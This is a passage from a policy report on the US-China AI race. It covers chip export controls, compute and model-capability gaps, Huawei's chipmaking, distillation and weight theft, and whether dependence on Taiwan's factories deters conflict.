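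Congress may take some of these decisions away from the company and the president. On 8 December, a senior House Republican released the text of a defence bill that would further restrict China's access to AI chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). BIS can reverse its own rules in a day, as it did with the H200, but it could not reverse a statute.

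### Do the controls help or hurt the United States?

David Feith, a former National Security Council official, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations support the controls, arguing that they preserve the American lead in compute. China cannot yet make enough good AI chips to replace the ones it would otherwise buy, so every chip Washington withholds leaves Chinese developers with less compute for training or serving users.

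The worldwide chip shortage strengthens this argument. Suppose factories can make 100 chips, and the United States gets 90 and China gets 10. If ten of the American chips go to China instead, the United States goes from having nine times as many chips as China to having four times as many. The January rule is supposed to prevent this, but customers have booked all of TSMC's capacity for the generation of chips that includes the H200, so it is hard to see how an exporter could be sure that a large Chinese order would take nothing from American customers.

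Critics, among them Paul Triolo and Chatham House, a London think tank, argue that the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency. Before 2022, a Chinese AI company had little reason to choose a Huawei chip over a better one from Nvidia, which also had twenty years of software behind it. The controls gave Huawei customers who could no longer buy Nvidia's best chips. Those customers pay for Huawei's next chips and find the faults in its software, helping it improve faster than subsidies alone would have allowed.

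Supporters answer that Beijing's push for self-sufficiency began years before the controls. The H200s in Hong Kong are good evidence for their view. China's government was offered some of the chips it had lacked, but kept most of them out to protect its own chipmakers. If sales do not stop China from building its own industry, the US loses less by refusing to sell than critics suggest. Triolo could reply that Beijing refused because it had learned from four years of controls not to rely on American suppliers. Both accounts are plausible, and under either one, renewed sales would probably not persuade China to give up making its own chips.

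Supporters also say that Chinese chipmakers are short of machines and memory, not customers. This reply is strong as long as the equipment controls hold. It would be much weaker if Huawei's reported EUV prototype led to volume production, because China could then meet the demand that the chip controls created.

The damage to alliances is easier to see. Partners had already protested against the diffusion rule when Washington dropped it, and eighteen months later a new rule imposed licence requirements on five more countries. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the new country requirements if they file monthly reports. A Singaporean cloud company may therefore need a licence for the same GPUs that an American competitor in Singapore can import without one, which Singaporeans could see more as industrial policy than as a security measure.

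Supporters can argue that the restrictions target the trade routes smugglers use and that honest buyers can still apply for licences, but repeated changes to the rules weaken this argument. A government in South-East Asia that planned data centres around the rules of January 2025 has had to change its plans twice. If such governments conclude that American supplies are unreliable, Huawei will gain customers outside China too. Washington also needs the Netherlands and Japan to help restrict exports of chipmaking machines, and each quarrel over chips may make them less willing.

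### A fair measure of success

People on both sides often judge the controls by the wrong standard. Smuggled chips do not prove that the controls failed, because controls can reduce China's supply without stopping every shipment. A good Chinese model does not prove failure either, since its developers might have built a better one with more chips. Low output at Huawei does not prove success if Chinese companies can rent or smuggle the chips they need.

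A fairer test compares all the compute Chinese developers can use, including licensed, smuggled, rented and domestically made chips, with what they would have had without the controls. Analysts would have to estimate how many more chips Chinese companies would have bought in an open market. They should also count the drawbacks of the controls, including faster growth in China's own chip industry and weaker cooperation from allies.

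The effect of export controls depends heavily on the period considered. Suppose that in an open market, China would import 100 units of compute in the first year and make 5 itself, with imports doubling and domestic production growing by half every year. Suppose also that controls would stop 70 per cent of the imports but make domestic production triple every year. The table shows the new compute China would gain each year.

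| Years after the first | No controls | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105 | 35 |
| 2 | 411 | 165 |
| 4 | 1,625 | 885 |
| 6 | 6,457 | 5,565 |
| 7 | 12,885 | 14,775 |

In this invented example, the controls cut China's new compute by almost half after four years but increase it after seven. A year later, China's total stock of chips would overtake the stock it would have had without controls. Tripling domestic production every year for seven years means more than two-thousandfold growth, which would be extraordinary for a chip industry without the best machines. If production grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, the controls would reduce China's new compute for almost twelve years.

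Someone who expects superintelligence by 2030 can therefore support the controls and accept the risk of a stronger Chinese chip industry in the mid-2030s, but that risk has to count for much more if one expects AI to spread slowly, as electricity did.

Nobody has the data to fill in such a table with confidence, but prices in China would help. If smuggled GPUs sell there for only slightly more than the official price elsewhere, buyers are finding enough of them and the controls are having little effect. A large and lasting premium would mean the chips are scarce. The same test works for rented compute. The first good chance to apply it will come after 17 February 2027, when overseas data centres above the threshold must have a licence or stop serving Chinese customers at that scale.

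## How large is the American lead, and can it be kept?

In 2026 Nvidia will ship about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei, its main Chinese rival. The United States has perhaps seven to nine times as much AI compute in operation as China. Yet the best American models are only about four to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Export controls protect the lead in compute much better than the lead in models.

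### Chips made in a year

AI chips differ greatly in computing power, so analysts convert them to a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's chips would then provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's, or at most 6 per cent within Epoch's range of uncertainty.

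A lower figure is common in Washington. Feith's testimony to a Senate committee, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), put American production in 2026 at about 6.89 million B300-equivalents and Huawei's at 62,000 to 160,000, or 1 to 2 per cent of the American total. The B300 is a newer Nvidia chip, worth about 2.5 H100s. Feith took these numbers from *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The 6.89 million covers all American chip designers, including Google and Amazon. Both ends of the Huawei range are forecasts from 2025. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's output to fall to 62,000 because of manufacturing bottlenecks, while Bloomberg expected it to rise to 160,000.

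That range is about 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, so Epoch's newer estimate is more than twice the upper figure. Epoch counts chips that use stockpiled, smuggled or lower-grade memory, which probably explains much of the difference. The last column of the table shows Epoch's unit estimates multiplied by each chip's approximate rating in H100-equivalents, which is 0.76 for the older Ascend 910C and 0.5 for the Ascend 950. The total is close to Epoch's own total.

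| Huawei chip, 2026 | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 375,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 327,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 862,000 |

About two-fifths of this output depends on foreign memory, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year.

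### Compute in operation

China has more compute than its own factories could have supplied, because its companies have also bought, smuggled and rented Nvidia chips. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage in total compute at about 9 to 1. Dan Wang puts it at about 7 to 1 in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

Neither ratio can be very precise. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, but the estimate's range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Rented chips add to the uncertainty. Avdeev (2026), writing for the Russian site ServerNews, reports a forecast that foreign cloud services would give Chinese companies the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast predates the November rule on remote access.

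A country's total compute is also a poor guide to what any one developer can do. CSIS argues that China needs only enough compute in one place for one developer to match the largest American training runs. The gap is wider when measured by compute at a single site. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s in operation. This is about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre by computing power.

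Cottier and Bye relied mainly on satellite images. The number and size of the cooling units on a roof indicate how much heat a building can get rid of, and therefore how much power its servers can use. Coloured smears in one image showed that the fans were turning. Estimates of Huawei's sales then suggested which chips were inside. The resulting estimate ranges widely, from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the high end is only about an eighth of the figure for Colossus 2.

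According to Epoch AI, the largest AI site in August 2024 had about 80,000 H100-equivalents, and the record has doubled every seven months since. The Huawei Horinger site reached the August 2024 size two years later, in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will have only 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

Cottier and Bye name two other Chinese sites that may be slightly larger than Horinger. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report that Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, has built a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips, and has switched on part of it. Horinger gets its 81,000 H100-equivalents from 170 megawatts, so a full gigawatt of similar servers would provide about 480,000. The largest American site would then have about 2.4 times the computing power of the largest Chinese one, down from 14 times. But filling the Z.ai site would take more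 than half of the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026, so it will probably take a long time.

### The best models

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI models into one score. By this measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

That comparison includes few models from 2026. A newer one from Epoch AI compares open-weight models, the strongest of which are mostly Chinese, with closed ones. Since January the open models have been four months, or 8 points, behind on average. Epoch AI calculated from models released since September 2024 that the frontier usually advances 14 points a year, so 8 points should take almost seven months. The measured lag is shorter because it runs from the date when a closed model first reached the same score,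 so when a new American model jumps ahead, the gap in points grows at once but the lag in months does not.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). The gap may have narrowed in October, when Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the model scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on that index, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026). The same article cites a different index on which Kimi reached the level of an American model within 93 days.

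Hacking ability matters more to governments than most test scores. In July, British and American evaluators gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 a score of 32.2 per cent on cyber tasks, against an average of 76.2 per cent for leading American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Five months later, the UK's AI Security Institute published results for a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on simulated networks that models try to break into (AISI, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*). It did about as well on three of them as an Anthropic model released in June, although neither model completed the hardest network. That is a gap of four months, or five counting from November, when Moonshot released the weights.

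Wang puts the overall American lead at six to nine months. The Stanford AI Index, as summarised by Caixin Global (2026), found the top American and Chinese models only 2.7 per cent apart, but a small difference in score can take many months to close. All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. If American companies hold back better models than Chinese companies do, the real lead is longer.

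### Why the model gap is so much smaller

A large gap in compute can amount to a short gap in time because compute grows so fast. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, counting both extra chips and better methods. A rival with the same methods but only 1/R of the compute is behind by

log R ÷ log G years

Assume that compute for training grows fourfold each year and that better methods make it three times as productive, so that G is 12. Parrack thinks a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. The lag is then

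log 3.5 ÷ log 12 ≈ 0.5 years

or six months, close to what the tests show. With a ratio of 9 to 1 the lag would still be less than 11 months. The growth rates are only assumptions, but they matter as much as the ratio. If progress slowed until G was only 4, a ratio of 3.5 would mean a lag of almost 11 months. The same shortage of chips leaves a follower further behind in time when the frontier moves slowly.

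A follower also doesn't have to repeat all of the leader's research. The leader pays for the experiments that fail, and its competitors can often learn which approach worked from a paper, a product or a former employee. China produces ideas as well as using them, with 41 per cent of the top AI papers according to Caixin Global's summary. Chinese developers that publish their models' weights let competitors study and build on their work. Epoch says scarce chips give these developers a strong reason to write more efficient software. Smuggled and rented chips also help, especially if one developer can use many of them together.

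The shortage of compute is more obvious once a model has users. Take the one-trillion-weight model from the start of this report, which needed 6 × 10²⁵ calculations to train. It needs about two calculations per weight for each word-piece it reads or writes. If 100 million people each used 10,000 word-pieces a day, the daily total would be

2 × 10¹² × 10⁸ × 10⁴ = 2 × 10²⁴ calculations

Serving these people for 30 days would take as much compute as the first round of training did. A country with a ninth of the compute might therefore train a model almost as good but run only a ninth as many copies, a difference that tests of the best model don't measure.

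### How fast is Chinese chipmaking improving?

Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, does half as many 8-bit calculations a second as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. The 950DT version has slightly faster memory than the H100, so it is more competitive at serving models than at training them. Epoch assumes that the 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000, in which case they deliver the same memory speed per dollar. In September, Huawei showed an accelerated plan for its next chips, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Epoch still expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, because Nvidia is also improving.

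Part of China's problem is manufacturing. SMIC, the Chinese foundry that Huawei relies on, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre with its best process, while TSMC fits 224 million with the process it uses for Nvidia's Rubin. A larger share of SMIC's chips are also defective. Estimates that the Institute for Progress collected in 2025 put the share of Huawei's Ascend chips that work at 5 to 20 per cent, against a likely 60 to 80 per cent for Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation before Rubin.

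Huawei probably made the Ascend 950's dies smaller for this reason, at about 4 square centimetres instead of 6.65. Under the simple defect formula given earlier, a factory that gets 12.5 per cent good dies at the larger size would get about 29 per cent at the smaller one, but each die would have less computing power.

Memory is the tightest limit for now. Epoch cites forecasts that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will increase the wafers it starts for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. That is very fast growth from almost nothing. Epoch estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, but will have only 11 times as much in 2028. Meanwhile, the computing power that Nvidia pairs with each gigabyte will rise from 2.7 to 9 times Huawei's:

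- 2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200
- 2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output in 2028 would be about 1 per cent of Nvidia's, even after a huge expansion of Chinese memory production. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Epoch projects that Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s, about a seventh of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

Chinese EUV machines could change this forecast, but Epoch does not expect them to matter until after 2030, despite Huawei's reported aim of volume manufacturing in 2027. Huawei also plans to stack two layers of circuits, a method it calls LogicFolding. It reports that its first stacked phone chip fits 54 per cent more transistors into the same area. Export controls do not cover most of the tools used to bond the layers.

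Stacking large AI chips is much harder than stacking small phone chips, because both layers have to work and large dies are more likely to have defects. If 70 per cent of small phone dies are good, about half of the stacked pairs will work. At the same defect rate, only 12 per cent of large AI dies are good, so about 1 per cent of pairs will work. Huawei doesn't plan a stacked Ascend until 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to stack denser layers.

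Software also holds Chinese chips back. According to Epoch, DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. But Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. If the claim is true, Chinese hardware can now train large models, though perhaps slowly and at a high price.

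Imports could increase China's compute much faster than its own factories can. IFP estimated that with no exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026. If smugglers took 4 per cent of American chips, the ratio would drop to about 11 to 1. If Washington allowed sales of the B30A, a chip with half the power of a B300, the ratio would be about 4 to 1. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong have about two-thirds as much processing power as everything Huawei will make this year. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) forecast that three million H200s would have given China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

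### Electricity and money

China's clearest advantage is electricity. IFP notes that China's generating capacity is several times that of the United States. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China's construction of power plants could help it narrow the AI gap.

Horinger needs the extra power because its chips are less efficient. Colossus 2 uses about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), so it gets about two and a half times as much compute from each megawatt as Horinger does. Cheap, plentiful power makes this inefficiency tolerable, but it cannot replace missing chips. Reports suggest that about a quarter of the server racks around Horinger are empty.

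American companies have far more money to invest than Chinese ones. Alibaba plans to invest less than $18 billion a year, while the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend an average of more than $160 billion each in 2026. Chan notes that Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion on AI facilities in 2025. Caixin Global puts private American investment in AI at $285.9 billion. Private investment understates China's effort, since the state pays for much of it, but no published Chinese programme comes close to the American total. American spending on this scale depends on investors who expect large profits and could lose patience sooner than a government would.

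### Copying a model by asking it questions

A company can spend billions of dollars on a model and lose part of its advantage to a customer who distils it. Distillation works best for skills such as programming, where each answer shows how to solve a problem step by step.

In 2026, Anthropic reported distillation involving 16 million exchanges and 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily exceed, so none of the accounts would necessarily have looked suspicious. If each exchange contained 2,000 word-pieces, the total would be 32 billion. A first round of training on ten trillion word-pieces uses about 300 times as much text. Distillation on this scale can therefore improve the later stages of training, where a small number of good examples makes a large difference, but it cannot replace the earlier stages.

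A developer cannot take the lead by copying another model's answers, because it has to wait for a better model to appear and cannot learn much about questions it never asked. It also still needs chips to serve its own customers. But copying lets it skip much of the expensive trial and error, and it may end up only a few months behind.

Feith complained in June that Washington had recognised the problem but taken no action beyond a White House memo. Congress was considering a bill to identify foreign companies that copy American models and share that information with the models' owners. Companies can close suspicious accounts and limit heavy use, but stricter checks annoy honest customers, and a determined competitor can buy answers through resellers.

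Anthropic's plan for a "commanding" democratic lead by 2028 includes action against distillation, tighter controls on compute and faster adoption of AI. The company would gain commercially from weaker Chinese competition, so its estimate of the damage from distillation needs independent checking.

### Theft of weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model itself rather than an imitation. One trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over two hours. A company can slow theft by limiting how much data leaves the computers that hold the weights. At 10 gigabytes a day, transferring the same file would take 100 days, and security staff would have more time to notice.

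In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American think tank, set out five levels of security for model weights. The first should stop amateurs, the second professional hackers looking for easy targets, and the third criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The fourth should withstand routine operations by the leading cyber powers, and the fifth their highest-priority operations. Parrack, citing RAND, says frontier companies are not on course to protect themselves against a state and would probably need help.

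The higher security levels slow research because they restrict who can access the weights, and the people who improve a model need to use it. Amodei gave protection against theft as one reason for delaying Anthropic's next model, which fits Parrack's argument that a slower pace would give companies time to improve security.

If China stole the best American model tomorrow, it could match the quality of American answers but could not produce as many, because it has fewer chips to run the model on. It would also have only that version unless its developers learned how to train the next one. For this reason, the training methods could be more valuable than the weights. They are also harder to guard, since an engineer can remember many of them.

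### Researchers who move

So far the movement of researchers has mostly helped the United States. Wang writes that American companies attract many Chinese researchers with higher salaries, talented colleagues and much more compute. The draw of compute makes the lead in chips partly self-sustaining, because people who want to run large experiments go where the chips are.

America's openness to foreign researchers is a risk if they later go home or talk to former colleagues. Stricter vetting would reduce leaks of knowledge but could drive away the people who helped to create the lead. A researcher whom Washington turns away may join DeepSeek instead of contributing to American models for years. There are no good public figures on how much knowledge travels in each direction.

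### Open weights

AISI points out that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and that nobody can recall the model after its release. The institute's tests suggest that anyone with enough chips can now run a model about as good at hacking as an Anthropic model from June. For a government worried about criminals or terrorists, the gap between closed and open models may therefore matter more than the gap between the United States and China.

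Open release also spreads Chinese technology. A hospital in Brazil or a factory in Indonesia may prefer a free model from a few months ago to a better one it must rent from an American company. American developers benefit too, because they can study the same models, but companies gain influence over standards and tools when others adopt their models.

### What is a lead of a few months worth?

Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can close most of the gap overnight through distillation or theft. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute might let an American company do research about 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart. At that rate, and with no leaks, the Chinese company would make just over six months of progress for every twelve months of American progress, and the gap would grow by almost six months a year. But the gap between American and Chinese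 models has averaged seven months since 2023 without growing steadily. Published ideas, copying and clever engineering could each have kept it from growing steadily, or extra compute may speed up research less than Parrack thinks.

Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, describes how Washington and the American companies acted in November 2026 against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation all at once. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the American lead could grow to nine months as a result. If it does, China's developers have depended heavily on American chips and models. If the lead stays about the same, their own methods have probably mattered more than Washington believed.

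Even a secure six-month lead matters little where people are slow to use it. An air force that takes ten years to introduce an aircraft gains little from having a better model six months before its rivals. Six months can matter much more in cyber defence. AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as advance notice of what attackers will soon be able to do. Software companies can use that time to find and repair weaknesses, but this only helps if people install the repairs.

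Compute offers a more lasting advantage. Parrack argues that the United States could slow research and still be ahead, because it could run about nine times as many AI workers even if both countries had equally good models. If the United States had nine units of compute and China had one, and each spent half a unit on research, they would have 8.5 and 0.5 units left for other work, a ratio of 17 to 1. If three American companies each matched China's research budget separately, the ratio would still be 15 to 1.

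Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute when the United States could not. A national lead of 9 to 1 could then shrink to 1.8 to 1 in the contest to build one model, if the largest American developer controlled a fifth of American compute and a single Chinese project used everything China has. That project would leave Chinese companies with no compute to serve their customers, so Beijing would be unlikely to attempt it unless it expected an enormous gain.

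A lead of months would matter most if AI began to do most of the research on its successors, because the leader could then pull further ahead before anyone caught up. The leading company might also keep its best model for internal use. Competitors could not distil that model without being able to query it, so theft would become the quickest way to catch up, and the size of America's lead could depend on how well one company protected its servers.

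## Does dependence on Taiwan's factories and China's minerals restrain either side?

American AI companies depend on chips from Taiwan, an island that China claims and could blockade. American arms makers and chipmakers also need minerals that come mostly from Chinese refineries. China still needs foreign chipmaking machines, and its economy would suffer badly in a war over Taiwan. This dependence gives both governments reason to be careful, but also reason to find other suppliers. As they find them, the restraint weakens.

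### How a trade network becomes a weapon

Farrell and Newman (2019) argued in *Weaponised interdependence* that some countries would lose far more than others from a break in global trade. Many scholars had expected trade to make coercion harder, because countries that depend on one another would all lose from such a break. Networks of finance, information and production grow unevenly, as newcomers connect to the places that already have the most connections, so a few hubs end up handling most of the traffic.

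A state with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut an opponent off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. For example, the United States and its allies can shut a country's banks out of SWIFT, the messaging system behind most international payments. The state also needs an agency that can order such measures. The European Union had potential power over SWIFT but no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office, so it could act only when its members agreed unanimously.

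A state that loses access to foreign suppliers, or fears losing it, starts to build substitutes. In 2018 Washington cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American suppliers. Farrell and Newman note that this appears to have made Beijing rethink its reliance on foreign chipmakers.

Fishman (2026) points out in *How to Fight an Economic War* that a supply cutoff must also hurt the target much more than the state that imposes it. The harm must last, too. In January 2020 China provided about three-quarters of America's total supply of medical masks, and it restricted exports when the pandemic began. But within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. Advanced chips and refined rare earths take far longer to replace.

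### The silicon shield

Taiwan's chip industry is supposed to protect the island in two ways, according to ISDP's *The Silicon Shield Erosion*. China may hold back because a war would interrupt its own chip imports, and the United States may be more willing to defend Taiwan because it needs the chips too. Supporters of this "silicon shield" theory compare the chips to Kuwait's oil, according to the American think tank NIPP (2024).

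Estimates of China's dependence on Taiwanese chips vary. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Has the Shield Become a Snare?* says that Taiwan supplies up to 60 per cent of China's chip imports, while Domino Theory's *Is the Silicon Shield Real?* puts the share at about 36 per cent. Losing even the lower share would hurt Chinese electronics factories. But American controls keep most of TSMC's best AI chips from Chinese buyers, so few of these imports help China train frontier models.

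The Council on Foreign Relations thinks chips give China more to lose by attacking Taiwan, but doubts they would decide whether it attacks. It thinks China would almost certainly attack anyway if Taiwan formally declared independence.

China would also gain little by capturing the factories. Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, point out that TSMC's factories need foreign machines, software and chemicals, which would stop arriving. ASML and TSMC reportedly have a way to disable the most advanced machines remotely. In 2021, the scholars McKinney and Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own chipmaking equipment if China invaded.

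These are all forms of deterrence by denial, which works only if the attacker wants the factories. If Beijing's aim were to deprive the United States of chips, Taiwan would help it by wrecking the factories.

### When the shield becomes a target

The opposite argument is that China has less reason for restraint as it loses access to Taiwan's best chips. American imports of Taiwanese AI chips rose from $6.8 billion in 2022 to $110 billion in the twelve months to November 2025, according to Voronoi, a data website, while export controls reduced China's legal access to them. A 2022 commentary in the Taipei Times warned that cutting China off entirely could leave it with "nothing to lose by invading".

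Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) think, in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, that China might act if its leaders came to believe they were falling irrevocably behind in AI. It might not need to invade, since missiles could destroy the factories, as Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* notes. Stratechery therefore wants China to keep buying Nvidia's chips and to be able to order its own from TSMC, but would ban sales of chipmaking machines to Chinese factories.

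A simple calculation with invented figures shows how export controls could change Beijing's decision on whether to invade Taiwan. Suppose Beijing values control of the island at 100 and expects an invasion to bring military and trade losses of 40, whether or not it succeeds. An invasion would also stop Taiwan's chip production, which would hurt China but set back its American rival.

| Effect of an invasion on China | Before controls | After controls |
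|---|---|---|
| Military and trade losses | −40 | −40 |
| Loss of Taiwanese chips | −30 | −15 |
| Setback to American AI | +10 | +20 |
| Total, apart from the value of Taiwan | −60 | −35 |

If p is the chance of success, Beijing's expected gain is 100p − 60 before the controls and 100p − 35 after them. To expect a gain, Beijing would therefore need a chance of success of more than 60 per cent before the controls, but only more than 35 per cent afterwards.

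The calculation leaves out the silicon shield's effect on the United States. If dependence on Taiwan makes the United States more likely to fight, it also reduces China's chance of success. If that chance was 50 per cent before the export controls, when an invasion was not worthwhile, it would have to fall below 35 per cent to deter China afterwards.

An attack meant only to cut off the chip supply, with no hope of gaining Taiwan, is much harder to justify. With these figures, Beijing would have to value the setback to American AI at more than 55, the sum of its other losses. It might do so if it thought the United States was close to a decisive strategic advantage. But its public plans are mostly about adoption and give little sign that it thinks so, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect politics to matter more than AI in any decision about Taiwan.

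Simulation games offer some weak evidence that competition over AI could lead China to invade Taiwan. In about a third of the recent games described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), compute was the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan, and the Chinese side invaded to take TSMC's factories. But people playing a game about an AI race are likely to give AI more weight than China's leaders would.

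### Quarantine, blockade and invasion

China could quarantine, blockade or invade Taiwan. In a quarantine, its coast guard would claim the right to inspect ships and aircraft bound for the island, and might turn back only some of them. In a blockade, its navy and air force would try to stop nearly all traffic. An invasion would probably begin with missile strikes and include a blockade.

Bloomberg Economics (2026) modelled a US-China war over Taiwan, a year-long blockade, and a rise in tension short of a major crisis. It estimated that a war would cost the world $10.6 trillion in its first year. The Institute for Economics and Peace estimated on its website, Vision of Humanity, that a blockade would cost $2.7 trillion. The table shows the estimated change in GDP in the first year.

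| Scenario | Taiwan | China | United States | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War (Bloomberg Economics) | −40% | −11% | −6.6% | −9.6% |
| Blockade (Bloomberg Economics) | −12.5% | −8.9% | −3.2% | −5.3% |
| Blockade (Vision of Humanity) | almost −40% | −7% | not given | −2.8% |
| Higher tension (Bloomberg Economics) | not given | −0.6% | −0.2% | −0.2% |

The two blockade estimates differ by a factor of three for Taiwan and almost two for the world. USIP's *Costly Conflict* quotes an earlier Bloomberg estimate that a war would cost China 16.7 per cent of its GDP, one and a half times Bloomberg's newer figure. Rhodium Group, a research firm that has studied a blockade, says crucial data on chip supply chains are not public. Bloomberg's 40 per cent loss for Taiwan in a war is an assumption based on other modern conflicts, and its American figure leaves out any ban on Chinese minerals. The American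 loss could also be larger if AI shares crashed.

Even so, Bloomberg expects China to lose a larger share of its GDP than the United States in every scenario. The argument that China has less to lose therefore holds for advanced AI chips but not for the economy as a whole. A Chinese leader who wanted to win the AI competition by attacking Taiwan would have to accept a deep recession.

A quarantine could hurt China much less. Inspectors could let most cargo through, delay chips bound for American data centres, and relax the checks if the response was too strong. They would have to control flights as well as shipping, because AI chips are light and valuable enough to travel by air. The silicon shield offers less protection against a quarantine, since the factories would stay open and China could keep buying from them. The United States would have to accept Chinese control over Taiwan's trade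 or take the first military step. The interview *Taiwan's chips power the global economy. China holds the leverage* calls the shield "real" but "overrated" for a similar reason: China has options short of invasion that could still devastate Taiwan and the world economy.

Bloomberg Economics considers higher tension the most likely of its scenarios, perhaps with China trying to control more of the traffic around Taiwan. It considers both a total blockade and a war unlikely, because a blockade could easily turn into a war, and China's leaders could not be sure of winning one.

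### How much compute would be lost?

Without Taiwan's factories, the world would lose 62 per cent of its capacity to make the most advanced processors and 31 per cent of its capacity to make less advanced ones, according to Bloomberg. In a war, shortages of materials and shipping would reduce production further. Bloomberg assumes that output of advanced electronics outside China would fall by 75 per cent and that Chinese manufacturers would be 30 per cent short of chips.

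The loss of AI chips would be greater still, because TSMC makes nearly all the best ones. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that an invasion could reverse the West's advantage in chips and give China a decisive lead in AI. The advantage in new chips could indeed reverse. Huawei's expected output in 2026 is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, so the two companies would be about level if factories outside Taiwan could make only 4 per cent of Nvidia's chips.

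But the United States would keep the chips it already had, which give it perhaps seven to nine times as much compute as China. If American compute stopped growing and China's doubled every year, China would catch up after

log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 years to log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 years

An attack on Taiwan would probably take several years to change the balance, and could do so only if the United States failed to build other factories in that time. At its current output, Huawei would add less than half as much compute in a year as China already has, and much of that output depends on foreign memory that a war would also cut off.

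### Do American factories weaken the shield?

The Trump administration wants domestic factories to meet 40 per cent of American demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. Taiwan has said that moving 40 per cent of its chip capacity to the United States would be "impossible". Chips made in Arizona still go to Taiwan for packaging and testing, according to Stratechery. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick don't expect the United States to gain much independence from Taiwan before 2030.

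More American factories would make an attack on Taiwan less useful to China as a way of slowing American AI. If they cut the setback in the earlier example from 20 to 10, China would need a 45 per cent chance of success instead of 35. But the new factories would also give the United States less reason to fight for Taiwan. If that raised China's chance of success by more than ten percentage points, an attack would become more attractive overall.

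Pham and Scholten worry about this loss of American interest. They would accept a TSMC plant in Arizona as insurance, but oppose bringing the whole supply chain to the United States. Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024) rejects any link between chips and defence. A war to save the factories might well destroy them, since many of Taiwan's military targets are close to its industry.

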